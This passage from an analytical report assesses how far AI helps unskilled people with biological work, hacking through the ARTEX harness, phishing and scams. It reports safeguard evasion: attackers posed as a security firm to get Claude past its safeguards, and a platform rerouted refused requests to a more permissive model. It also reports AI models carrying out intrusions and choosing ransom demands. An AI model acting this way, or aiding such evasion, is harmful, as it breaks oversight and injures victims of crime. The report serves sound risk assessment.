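Of the 31 people without a workable plan, 27 had chosen a wrong combination and four a wrong method. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models made frequent errors on this task, but their coding of the results hid how many participants those errors had stopped.

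The 41% is a best case, because those who planned correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed even with a correct plan. If all 60 had planned correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed the DNA task, twice as many as did. AI would then have looked much more useful for this task.

Better advice on the DNA task would have changed the main result less. Completing the core sequence also required producing the virus, which only 18% of the AI group did, so even perfect advice on the DNA task alone could not have raised the completion rate above 18%. To raise it further, AI would also have had to help with work that depended more on technique.

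Rodriguez and colleagues then compared the models of mid-2025 with models from 2026. They report that the newer models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. The second improvement may matter more for novices, who often write such questions. But the study tested only the models' advice, and nobody in it did any laboratory work.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

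In October 2026, SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak argued in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience offers little protection. They say the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without it. They put learning to follow a long procedure and recognise common failures at weeks to months, learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions at months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has written about at years.

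They accept that a lack of expert judgement holds novices back, but argue that the simplest route to misuse does not require such judgement, and that critics treat the easy skills as if they were as hard to acquire as the rare ones. They point out that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, that 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer living things, and that some teenagers do laboratory work at home.

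Those figures show that many people can learn the basics, but they are weaker evidence that somebody can learn them alone and in secret. Students have teachers who notice mistakes, equipment that somebody else maintains, and classmates to copy. Active Site's novices had no teachers, so their results are a better guide, and they partly support both sides. Over half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells within eight weeks, as Jia and colleagues would predict. But 82% of that group failed to assemble DNA, and 88% failed to produce the virus.

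How much of that failure counts as a lack of tacit knowledge depends on the definition. Choosing the wrong materials is a mistake of ordinary knowledge, and a better model can correct it. Jia and colleagues use the term "weak" tacit knowledge for expert judgement that could be written down but usually stays in people's heads, to distinguish it from muscle memory. AI seems well suited to supplying this kind, since a user can describe a problem and ask what an expert would suspect, but muscle memory still takes practice, however good the advice is.

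Virologists, who know the manual work best, overestimated how many novices could do it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they came out. The typical virologist thought that 30% of novices would complete the core sequence without AI, more than four times the true figure. The sample included only 17 virologists, but their guesses give some reason to distrust experts who remember basic laboratory skills as easy.

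Jia and colleagues also cite Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, which argues that even skilled people fail if they cannot work together. Showing that one student can learn to pipette in a week does not really address that argument. But her cases are programmes that wanted weapons, often in quantity, and one person trying to copy a known virus might need much less shared knowledge.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what the easiest dangerous project requires. If it requires only basic skills, Jia and colleagues are right that the barrier is low and that better advice will lower it further. But if even that project involves failures that nobody has written about, years of experience still matter, unless AI learns to diagnose those failures too. This is hard to settle publicly because a convincing demonstration that a project is easy would come close to being instructions for it.

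### What forecasters expect from newer models

Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, the 17 virologists, and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Most of those surveyed expected AI to help novices a lot.

| Predicted share completing the core sequence (median) | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
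| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Even the superforecasters, who came closest, expected AI to double the completion rate. The trial could easily have failed to detect a doubling, so their forecast of AI's effect may have been more accurate than it looks in the table. But every group also overestimated how well novices would do without AI.

The results changed opinions about biological risk only slightly. Parry and colleagues asked about the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. When respondents imagined a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median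 estimate rose to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success only roughly doubled their original estimate, so they evidently think a skilled novice would still face many other obstacles to causing an epidemic.

They also predicted that in a repeat of the trial, 7% of novices would complete the core sequence with the AI models of 2026, and 11% with those of 2030. These forecasts look low given the later reanalysis, which traced part of the failure to mistakes that newer models no longer make. Parry and colleagues note that AI's scores on written tests have improved faster than most forecasters expected. The completion rate may not rise with the scores, but in a group of 77, only one or two more successes would raise it from 5% to 7%.

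No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published by early December 2026. Participants in Active Site's trial got its most recent models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, only in the trial's last few weeks. Righetti says four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and he wants a new trial about every six months. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to set up. He thinks money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run such a complicated trial.

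Because of this delay, the public evidence on novices is more than a year behind the technology. The trial fairly describes what beginners could do with the AI of mid-2025, but it is much weaker evidence about the AI of late 2026. The improvements that Rodriguez and colleagues found all suggest greater uplift.

### Five cases involving scientists

AI companies can see what people attempt with their models outside of trials. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used the company's Claude models for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and research techniques. All the users were working scientists. Anthropic did not claim that any of them intended harm, and it said the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat.

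Three cases concerned viruses. In one, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military research institute, would make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform's developer later changed the software so that requests Claude would refuse went to another company's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

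In another case, a researcher spent several weeks planning experiments to adapt a dangerous animal virus to mammals. Anthropic's filters kept this work off its stronger models, and the company judged that its weaker models had given mostly clerical help. The remaining virus case shows how much skilled time AI can save. A reseller's customer used Opus 5, a recent model, to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, from the central hypothesis to the statistical plan. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

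The other two cases involved state-supported research on venoms and toxins, with largely medical aims. One of the researchers told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. The filters mostly did not interfere. Anthropic says this was by design, because it built them to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, not to judge whether a professional's new project is legitimate.

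Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who said that nobody can tell from the cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. All of it concerned existing threats to public health, and the United States military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops. The disguised accounts might indicate secrecy, but they could equally have belonged to scientists who wanted the best available tools and lived in a country where they couldn't get them. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

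The cases provide almost no evidence on whether AI can turn a novice into a capable attacker, because everyone involved already had the skill. These skilled people used AI to save labour, and some went to considerable trouble to do so. If one of them was working for a weapons programme, AI would be helping an already capable programme work faster and more cheaply, and filters aimed at novices would catch only part of this misuse. Anthropic has concluded that it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

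The cases also do not rule out attempts by novices, because Anthropic chose unusual examples and can see only its own service. Anthropic also says that openly malicious requests, which its filters catch most easily, tend to come from unsophisticated people. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, warned in October 2026 that AI could change the biological threat, but said the outcome he feared had not yet occurred.

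Righetti also wants trials with experts, including tests of whether AI helps a team design something new. These would be harder to run than the trial with novices, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define. The work would also need closer supervision, because a team that succeeded might have made something dangerous.

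## ARTEX and break-ins by people who cannot hack

Hacking offers a kind of evidence that biology does not, because criminals and governments already use AI against real targets, and some of their victims keep records. In the second half of 2026, much of that evidence has concerned ARTEX, a free program that lets an AI model carry out a break-in with little human help. But this evidence has no comparison group, because nobody sees what a person who broke into a company with AI would have managed with only the internet. The nearest substitute is to ask how skilled the attacker already was, and investigators often don't know.

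### What ARTEX does

ARTEX is a harness, meaning software that gives an AI model tools and lets it carry out a long task. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike compares the model to a car's engine and the harness to the body and wheels. The user names a target and describes a goal in ordinary language. AI agents then survey the target's systems, look for weak points, try to get in and, if they succeed, copy data out. Companies hire penetration testers to do the same to their own networks, and ARTEX's developer said the program was meant for authorised tests of that kind.

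ARTEX does not include an AI model, so the user connects one from an American or Chinese company. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, which were cheap and capable and produced no visible objections when the user called the work a penetration test. If an American developer bans a hacker's account, the hacker therefore still has many other models to choose from. ARTEX also improves whenever the models do, without anyone rewriting it.

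The developer published ARTEX in July 2026, according to the FBI, and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse. By then others had copied and adapted it, and someone was selling a commercial version. In early November the security company Censys found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) gives a later count of 8,427 network addresses, about 90% of which first appeared after the withdrawal.

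That count doesn't measure the number of attackers. A panel can be counted more than once if its address changes, and ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) points out that researchers and professional testers run ARTEX too. Scans also miss panels behind firewalls. But the timing leaves little doubt that withdrawing the program failed to stop its spread.

### A state group and a three-hour break-in

The most detailed account of ARTEX in use concerns people who could already hack. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise*, published on 21 October 2026, describes a group Microsoft calls Storm-0940, which is aligned with the Chinese state and has been active since 2021. From September, the group used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations.

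Much of this effort failed. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports that in an unsuccessful four-day campaign in October, the group tried to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. Microsoft counted more than 151,000 failed attempts, peaking at 2,900 a minute. The next day the group turned to ConnectWise, a company that sells IT management software. ConnectWise's backup service had trusted access to many customers' Microsoft accounts, and the group used it to try to sign in to more than 2,250 separate customer environments. Microsoft did not say how many it got into.

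In several cases, the group went from first targeting an organisation to holding high-level access in under three hours, according to Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*. A person still seems to have been in charge. In *AI, Scripts, Operator*, the security company Huntress analysed its own records of the attack and found them consistent with scripted tools that an operator steered. Burke (2026), in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*, quotes Microsoft's description of attackers adding AI agents to "existing offensive security workflows". These accounts suggest that ARTEX saved skilled people a great deal of labour.

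The FBI issued its advisory on 13 November, and Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints most of it. The FBI states that various attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and others. In one campaign, attackers took personal information about some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

The three-hour figure in the advisory probably comes from Microsoft, although news reports have widely repeated it as the FBI's finding. The FBI footnotes it to an outside source, and Microsoft had published the same figure three weeks earlier. If the figure is Microsoft's, it measures how fast an experienced state group can work with AI, and a beginner might be much slower.

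The FBI also says that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. This may well be right, but it is a judgement about what the software makes possible, and the advisory does not document a beginner doing it. Of the two campaigns it singles out, one was Storm-0940's, and the advisory does not describe the skill of the people behind the other.

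According to the FBI, ARTEX is especially good at finding and exploiting systems that get less attention than a company's main products, such as supplier portals, old services and applications that one department built for itself. These closely match the obscure software that Carlini and colleagues argued attackers used to neglect.

### What officials have seen for themselves

CISA, the American agency that defends civilian government networks, states in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving ARTEX and similar harnesses by November. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has observed "a marked rise" in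 AI-assisted attacks since September.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), an announcement of 5 December, draws on investigations and victim reports. It adds police and other law enforcement bodies to the list of targets. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that a presidential order directs the agency to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the phrase is not an assessment of the software's ability.

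Neither CISA nor the FBI says how many incidents there were or how skilled the attackers were. Companies have been more specific and more dramatic. A Microsoft executive wrote of a "wave of AI-driven cyberattacks" since early October. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that Amazon found groups with Chinese links stealing the keys to other people's paid AI accounts and using those accounts to run the AI that searched for more keys. Attackers who do this pay almost nothing for computing.

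These companies sell protection, so they have some interest in alarming people. Officials are a useful but partial check on them, because the FBI took its count of control panels from Censys and probably took its three-hour figure from Microsoft. When an agency and a company report the same figure like this, both may be relying on a single observation.

Some of the public alarm lacked evidence. The FBI's November advisory came out during a run of outages at Microsoft, American banks and the aviation authority. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, reported that nothing linked them to ARTEX.

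### Script kiddies and the cases of 2025

The script kiddies of the 1990s ran programs that mostly did one fixed thing, and when a program failed, they rarely knew what to try next. Deciding what to do after a failure used to be a large part of a hacker's skill, but an AI agent can read the error and try something else. The FBI lists quick changes to failed requests among the signs of an AI-run attack.

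Several cases from 2025 became standard examples of AI turning amateurs into hackers, but most of them fit that description badly.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one operator had used its Claude models to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and then blackmail them. Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, write that the AI chose which data to take and how much to demand. One person did work that would normally have taken a team, but Anthropic called this operator sophisticated, so the case shows AI replacing labour more than know-how.

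The same Anthropic report has a better example of a novice. Another criminal used Claude to build ransomware and was selling it to others, although he seemed unable to write or fix the important parts himself.

Later in 2025 attackers used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. They got past its safeguards by posing as a security firm doing defensive tests. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself and a few of the intrusions succeeded, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a memo by the law firm Paul Weiss. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state group, which presumably already had capable hackers.

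The attacker's skill is unknown in the Mexican case. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, found that someone had used Claude from December 2025 to break into several Mexican government agencies and take about 150 gigabytes of data. Bloomberg published the findings in February 2026. Gambit did not identify the attacker, and some of the agencies denied that anyone had broken in.

In December 2025 Japanese police arrested a 17-year-old from Osaka over an attack on a chain of internet cafés that exposed the data of about seven million customers. He had used ChatGPT in the attack, but he was not a novice. Japanese newspapers reported that he had been teaching himself to program since primary school and had won a prize in a security competition.

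In a closer case, from early 2026, someone used commercial AI services to break into hundreds of FortiGate firewalls, devices meant to keep intruders out of a network. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, judged that the attacker had limited skills of his own. His AI-written software did what he needed but failed in unusual cases, and when he met a well-defended network he moved on to an easier one. Arete, a firm that helps victims recover, concluded in *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices* that AI improves efficiency but does not replace technical skill. That fairly describes one man's tools at the start of the year, but it is weaker evidence about a harness that runs on December's models.

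### "Fetch credit cards"

The clearest published evidence of unskilled people breaking in comes from criminals' own control panels. NorForge, a consultancy, found panels for a harness similar to ARTEX open to anyone on the internet and read what the users had typed. Sanabria (2026) reports in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* that the instructions included "fetch credit cards" and "fetch crypto", and that some of these worked. The harness mostly found elementary mistakes that programmers have known how to prevent for years.

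It failed against about 90% of its targets. An attempt cost the criminals $4.17 on average and a success about $50, which implies roughly one success in 12. Repeated failure might tire or deter a human burglar, but software can keep trying. The attacks are profitable despite the failures if an average break-in is worth more than $50.

NorForge could see only people careless enough to leave their panels open, so its sample probably overstates how inept criminals are. Somebody had also equipped the harness with software from hacking competitions, which takes some knowledge, although Sanabria puts the operators' technical ability at close to zero. The findings show that a person who can do little more than say what they want can sometimes rob a company, but we can't use them to estimate what share of AI-assisted criminals are beginners.

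### The logins that nobody used

Sanabria also uses the 2016 theft of data from Uber to show that criminals were short of labour long before they had AI. Two men hired a programmer to write a script that found which logins in a leaked list opened companies' private code. More than 100,000 logins worked. The men ranked the companies by how popular their websites were, and Uber came top.

According to Sanabria, they had time to use only one other login before they were arrested. They had bought the skill they needed from a programmer in a single purchase, but they did not have enough time to look through everything it had given them. At one login a day, a single person would need more than 270 years to get through 100,000.

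Other explanations could account for part of this. Uber paid the men $100,000 to delete the data and keep quiet, which may have made them less eager to start again. Many of the other logins may also have led to nothing worth stealing. Even so, it is hard to believe only two in 100,000 logins were worth exploring.

The other companies on the list were safe in 2016 because the two intruders were busy with Uber. A harness could try every company on the list, which would cost about $417,000 at NorForge's $4.17 per target. The comparison is loose, and the true cost might be lower, because the Uber intruders already had working logins while NorForge's criminals usually had to find their own way in. Criminals with less money could stop after the first thousand companies, for about $4,000.

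CISA writes that the new harnesses let attackers reach more organisations and try more routes into each, but do not change the techniques attackers use or the weaknesses they target. Britain's cyber security centre found lower costs in the attacks it had seen, but no new weaknesses and no tools that a typical attacker would have lacked before.

### Whether criminals have taken to it

For a long time criminals seemed unimpressed by AI. Sophos, a security company, read several criminal forums in 2023 and again for a report in January 2025, and found much scepticism and little sign of AI in real attacks. Some of that scepticism lasted into 2026. In May someone on a criminal forum advertised a custom AI for finding and exploiting software flaws. ZeroFox judged in *AI Ransomware Toolkit Automates Operations* (2026) that the seller was unlikely to advertise it again, because customers on the forum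 had been complaining about AI malware.

Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (July 2026) gives three reasons for the slow start. Criminals had trouble getting access to the best models, running them was expensive, and those whose existing methods made money had little reason to change. Researchers told Axios that all three obstacles were starting to weaken. Open-weight models were approaching the leading companies' models in hacking ability, and underground markets had begun to sell AI hacking as a service.

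Google's reports changed over the same period. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described AI as making attackers more productive at research, deception and writing malware in late 2025. The edition of 16 November 2026 is titled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*.

Since the events of autumn 2026, it is no longer true that criminals make little use of AI. It is harder to tell whether AI still does little for criminals without skill, because a control panel on the internet does not show how skilled its owner is. But there is reason to expect that it now helps them more. A chatbot in 2023 gave an unskilled person code that he had to run himself and fix when it broke. A harness runs and fixes the code for him, which removes the step where beginners used to get stuck.

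### Whether intent is now enough

Meyers told ABC News that harnesses have outsourced the capability to hack, and that "now you only need the intent to be successful". In the same interview he said that the AI had come up with no new kinds of attack and that "we know how to defend against this stuff". Both statements can be true if intent is enough only against companies that have left old security holes open.

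The attacker's aim then matters a lot. Someone willing to rob any company can try a few dozen and expect to get into some of them. Someone with a grudge against one particular hospital would have about an 8% chance of getting in on NorForge's figures, or less if the hospital is better protected than the companies in that sample, so intent alone is still far from enough. Poorly protected companies, however, can no longer rely on there being too many easy targets for attackers to get to them all.

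In October 2025, Schneier, Adkins and Evron expected the most skilled hackers to keep an edge "for now", although they thought AI agents already rivalled some elite humans. Part of the remaining edge is the ability to avoid detection. According to the FBI, ARTEX produces a lot of noisy traffic that may set off alarms, but it finishes before defenders can organise a response. That is enough for a thief who needs only an afternoon, but a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for two years has to stay undetected. Experts can also use the harness themselves, and Storm-0940's results suggest that they get more out of it than people who type "fetch crypto".

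How long experts keep their advantage over AI depends mostly on the models. Anyone can connect a newer model to ARTEX on the day it is released, so a comparison of experts and AI from early 2026 may already be out of date.

Breaking in is also only part of the crime. The attacker has to turn what he finds into money, which AI can help with if he chooses blackmail, and he has to avoid arrest. The Uber intruders and the Osaka teenager were all skilled enough to get in, and the police caught all three. The panels used by NorForge's criminals were so badly secured that, as the researchers pointed out, a more capable criminal could have got in and taken whatever they had stolen.

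## Scams and blackmail written for one victim

Fraud takes little training and no break-in, so a lack of skill has never made it rare, but most of it has stayed crude because labour was scarce.

### Why most fraud goes out in bulk

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley asked why only a small fraction of the nearly two billion internet users seemed to come to harm each year, even though many neglected basic security. His explanation was that a bulk attack costs almost the same however many people it reaches, whereas a criminal who works on victims one at a time has to find people worth much more than average. That rules out almost everybody, because wealth is so concentrated that fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average. The criminal also has to be able to tell from the outside who is rich.

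Another Microsoft paper, *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), notes that knowing the name of someone's dog will occasionally get a criminal into their bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than those accounts are worth. An attack that looks easy against one person can therefore lose money when tried on everybody. Combing through a million people's public posts for such details was impractical in 2011, but language models now do this sort of work cheaply.

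### Why an absurd story can pay

Bulk fraud is often less convincing than it could be. Herley, in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012), asked why scammers tell tales of West African riches that most people find comical. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but corresponding with the people who answer takes time. If someone asks questions for two weeks and then backs out, the scammer has worked two weeks for no money. Herley calls such people false positives. A far-fetched story drives most of them off before they reply, so the scammer spends time mainly on the most gullible.

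Suppose, for example, that a scammer can send a million people either a plausible letter or an absurd one, and everyone who falls for it pays $2,000.

| Invented example | Plausible letter | Absurd letter |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 1,000 | 100 |
| People who end up paying | 20 | 15 |
| Income | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| Profit if each reply takes $50 of a person's time | −$10,000 | $25,000 |
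| Profit if AI handles each reply for $0.50 | $39,500 | $29,950 |

A scammer who answers by hand loses money on a plausible letter, even though more people fall for it than for an absurd one. When AI answers instead, the plausible letter earns more than the absurd one. If real costs are close to these, AI removes the reason for telling an absurd story, and everyone else would lose the warning that the absurdity gave them.

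Herley also found that if the share of people who would pay falls to a tenth of what it was, the number a scammer can find profitably may fall to a thousandth. He worked this out from a model and did not interview scammers, many of whom may simply have copied a letter that had worked for somebody else.

### What a tailored attack has to earn

The same reasoning gives a simple test for whether a particular person, such as the pensioner in the first section, is worth a tailored attack. An attack pays when

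chance of success × net gain from a success > cost of the attempt.

Suppose that 2% of attempts succeed. The criminal pays for about 50 attempts to get one success, so the gain from that success has to cover the cost of all 50. The table compares a person who does $200 of research on each target with an AI system that does the same research for $0.50. These figures are invented too. The last column adds $100 for moving the money after each success, for example by paying someone to pass it through their bank account.

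| Who does the research | Cost of one attempt | Gain needed | Gain needed if moving the money costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | $200 | More than $10,000 | More than $10,100 |
| AI | $0.50 | More than $25 | More than $125 |

Far more people could lose $125 than $10,100, so many more people become worth targeting. The cost of moving the money, which hardly mattered before, now makes up 80% of the threshold. Making the AI free would lower the threshold only from $125 to $100, and halving its success rate to 1% would raise it only to $150. A criminal in this position would save much more by finding a cheaper way to move money than by using a cheaper model.

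Even then, the $100 figure may oversimplify the problem. *Security, Cybercrime and Scale* argues that a technically possible attack can be unprofitable if suitable victims are hard to find or the attack is hard to turn into money. If the people who move stolen money can handle only ten transfers a day, a gang that deceives a thousand people a day will still collect from only ten.

### Secrets in old company email

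Blackmail depends on tailoring even more than fraud does, because the criminal has to find out what each victim wants to hide. Carlini and colleagues argue that AI will make this worthwhile against ordinary people. A ransomware victim who has a backup may refuse to pay, but an intruder who could read every message on the computer might find something the victim would pay more to keep secret.

To test this, they used half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's correspondence and asked it to identify the other people. It correctly identified one employee's wife and a colleague he was having an affair with from remarks scattered across many messages, although nobody had told it there was an affair.

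The search cost several thousand dollars, or more than $20 per employee, and no other model tested could do it reliably. It found one affair, so a blackmailer would have needed several thousand dollars from that one man to break even. Searching for passwords was much cheaper. Conventional software searched the whole archive for $1.50 and found just over 300 passwords. Inexpensive AI models found more than 600, with fewer false alarms, but cost $60 to $100.

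Carlini and colleagues concede that some of these attacks were still too expensive to use widely in May 2025. They expected prices to fall, noting that GPT-4o mini was more than 100 times cheaper than GPT-4 was at launch and better at finding the passwords. If the search for affairs became cheaper by the same factor, it would cost less than a dollar per employee.

An AI model also searched 540 photographs that one of the researchers had taken with his phone in 2024, and recovered his relatives' identities, dates of birth from scanned documents, and medical information from an invoice. When the researchers translated a sample of the emails into Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, conventional software found only 21 passwords, less than a tenth of its English total, while the AI's totals varied by no more than 6% between languages.

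The experiments cover only the search. A blackmailer still has to get hold of the files, which harnesses like ARTEX could help with, and the victim might go to the police or refuse to pay. The nearest real case is that of the operator who used Claude to blackmail at least 17 organisations, but Carlini's argument is mostly about private individuals.

### Will people click?

A phishing message impersonates somebody to get the recipient to click a link or give away a password. Researchers can test phishing on real people without taking their money, so there are many more experiments on it than on blackmail.

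The early studies are now mainly of historical interest. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), by Harvard researcher Fred Heiding and others, estimated that an ordinary phishing attempt cost $0.25 and a fully automated, tailored one cost $0.34. In that experiment, people who used psychological techniques still wrote more persuasive emails than GPT-4.

By 2024, AI seemed to have caught up with human experts. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested 101 people, mostly recruited around universities, who had been told to expect targeted marketing emails. An AI system looked up each person online and wrote to them. Its emails persuaded 54% to click, the same share as emails by human experts. The figure was 56% when a person helped the AI, and 12% for ordinary phishing emails.

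Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate behind the measured 54% could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. The comparison with experts was also uneven, because the experts wrote one email to suit everyone in their group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. Heiding and colleagues calculated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable with a large audience. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, came out in June 2026, but it reports the same click rates from 2024 models.

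The best current evidence comes from a much larger experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), which tested 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular security training. The researchers started with only email addresses. They used open-weight models on their own computers to write phishing emails to employees for whom a web search found information, and a senior researcher wrote emails to 100 such employees by hand.

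| Email | People sent it | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored by a person | 100 | 24.2% |
| Tailored by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |

People clicked on the AI's tailored emails about two and a half times as often as on the generic ones, but some of that difference may come from who received them. The tailored emails went only to people with information online, while most of the generic emails went to people without any. When people with information online got a generic email, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked, depending on the group. A fairer estimate is that tailoring somewhat less than doubled the click rate.

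Czybik and colleagues found that people with the most information about them online were the least likely to click on a tailored email. They had expected the opposite, and they conclude that a large public profile is not necessarily a weakness.

The human expert's emails still drew clicks far more often than the AI's, but each click cost much more. The expert spent seven minutes on each email and 24.2% of recipients clicked, so each click took about half an hour of work. The AI's emails cost about three cents each, or 30 cents a click.

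These costs also give a rough check on the invented example. Nobody measured how many clicks would have led to a loss, but if we guess one in 50, only 0.2% of attempts would succeed, a tenth of the rate in the example. At three cents an attempt, the criminal would still need just $15 from each success to break even, before the cost of moving the money.

The university had warned its staff to expect phishing, and the researchers avoided the stronger models available online, so a real attack might do better. They did arrange for their emails to bypass the spam filter, but this mattered little, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when they tested it. The difference from Heiding's 54% is harder to explain, since the two experiments used different people, models and warnings. Neither rate is much evidence of how often a stranger's email works on the general public.

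### Inside the scam compounds

The criminals who put the most work into each victim have so far relied on forced labour. In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends someone by text message, builds trust over weeks or months, and persuades them to invest in a fake cryptocurrency platform. Gangs run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, mostly survivors of human trafficking, and the rest included managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

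In one operation in Myanmar, 87% of the roughly 300 staff contacted strangers and chatted with them from scripts. The others managed the business, took the victims' money and laundered it. The chatters had to drop anyone who had little money, seldom replied or kept expressing doubts. Herley's model would predict this filtering when conversation takes a lot of staff time, although these gangs filtered people with questions and patience rather than with absurd stories like those in the Nigerian letters.

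The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said their operations used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to improve their prose, draft replies and write in languages they did not speak, including Arabic, Spanish and French. Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance, whereas most of the attackers using ARTEX preferred them.

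None of the insiders described a scam that ran on AI from beginning to end. The main obstacle was that trafficked workers still cost the gangs less than the models. Gressel and colleagues expect this to change as AI gets cheaper and the police raid more compounds. INTERPOL (2026) reported in March that scam centres around the world still involved hundreds of thousands of people, many of them trafficked.

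AI might also be better than people at running these scams. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers exchange messages for a week with two strangers, one of whom was secretly an AI. At the end, each stranger asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten volunteers (46%) and the human persuaded four (18%). Volunteers also trusted the AI more and sent it most of their messages.

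The human partners were university employees with six hours' training, and a scammer with months of practice might have done better. The two strangers also recommended different apps, so some volunteers may simply have preferred one app. And installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. The experiment is better evidence that AI can keep up a friendship for a week than that it can take people's money.

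According to the insiders, senior staff always take over when it is time to get the money, because one mistake can waste weeks of work. Their time therefore limits how much the gangs could grow by automating the rest. In the Myanmar operation, AI could in principle replace about 260 people who chat with victims, but the remaining 40 would still have to launder the proceeds, run the business and deal with every victim who was ready to invest.

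Automation would also make scam operations harder for outsiders to learn about. Outsiders know a good deal about the compounds because people get out and describe them, and an operation run mostly by AI would have far fewer witnesses.

### How much of the loss is due to AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. Losses reported for 2025 came to $20.9 billion, 26% more than the year before, according to PPC Land, a news site about online advertising. For the first time, IC3 also counted complaints that mentioned AI. It received 22,364, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. The table compares those losses with IC3's totals for the same types of crime.

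| Type of crime | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise (impersonating a boss or supplier) | $3 billion | $30 million | 1% |
| Technical support scams | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 1% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |

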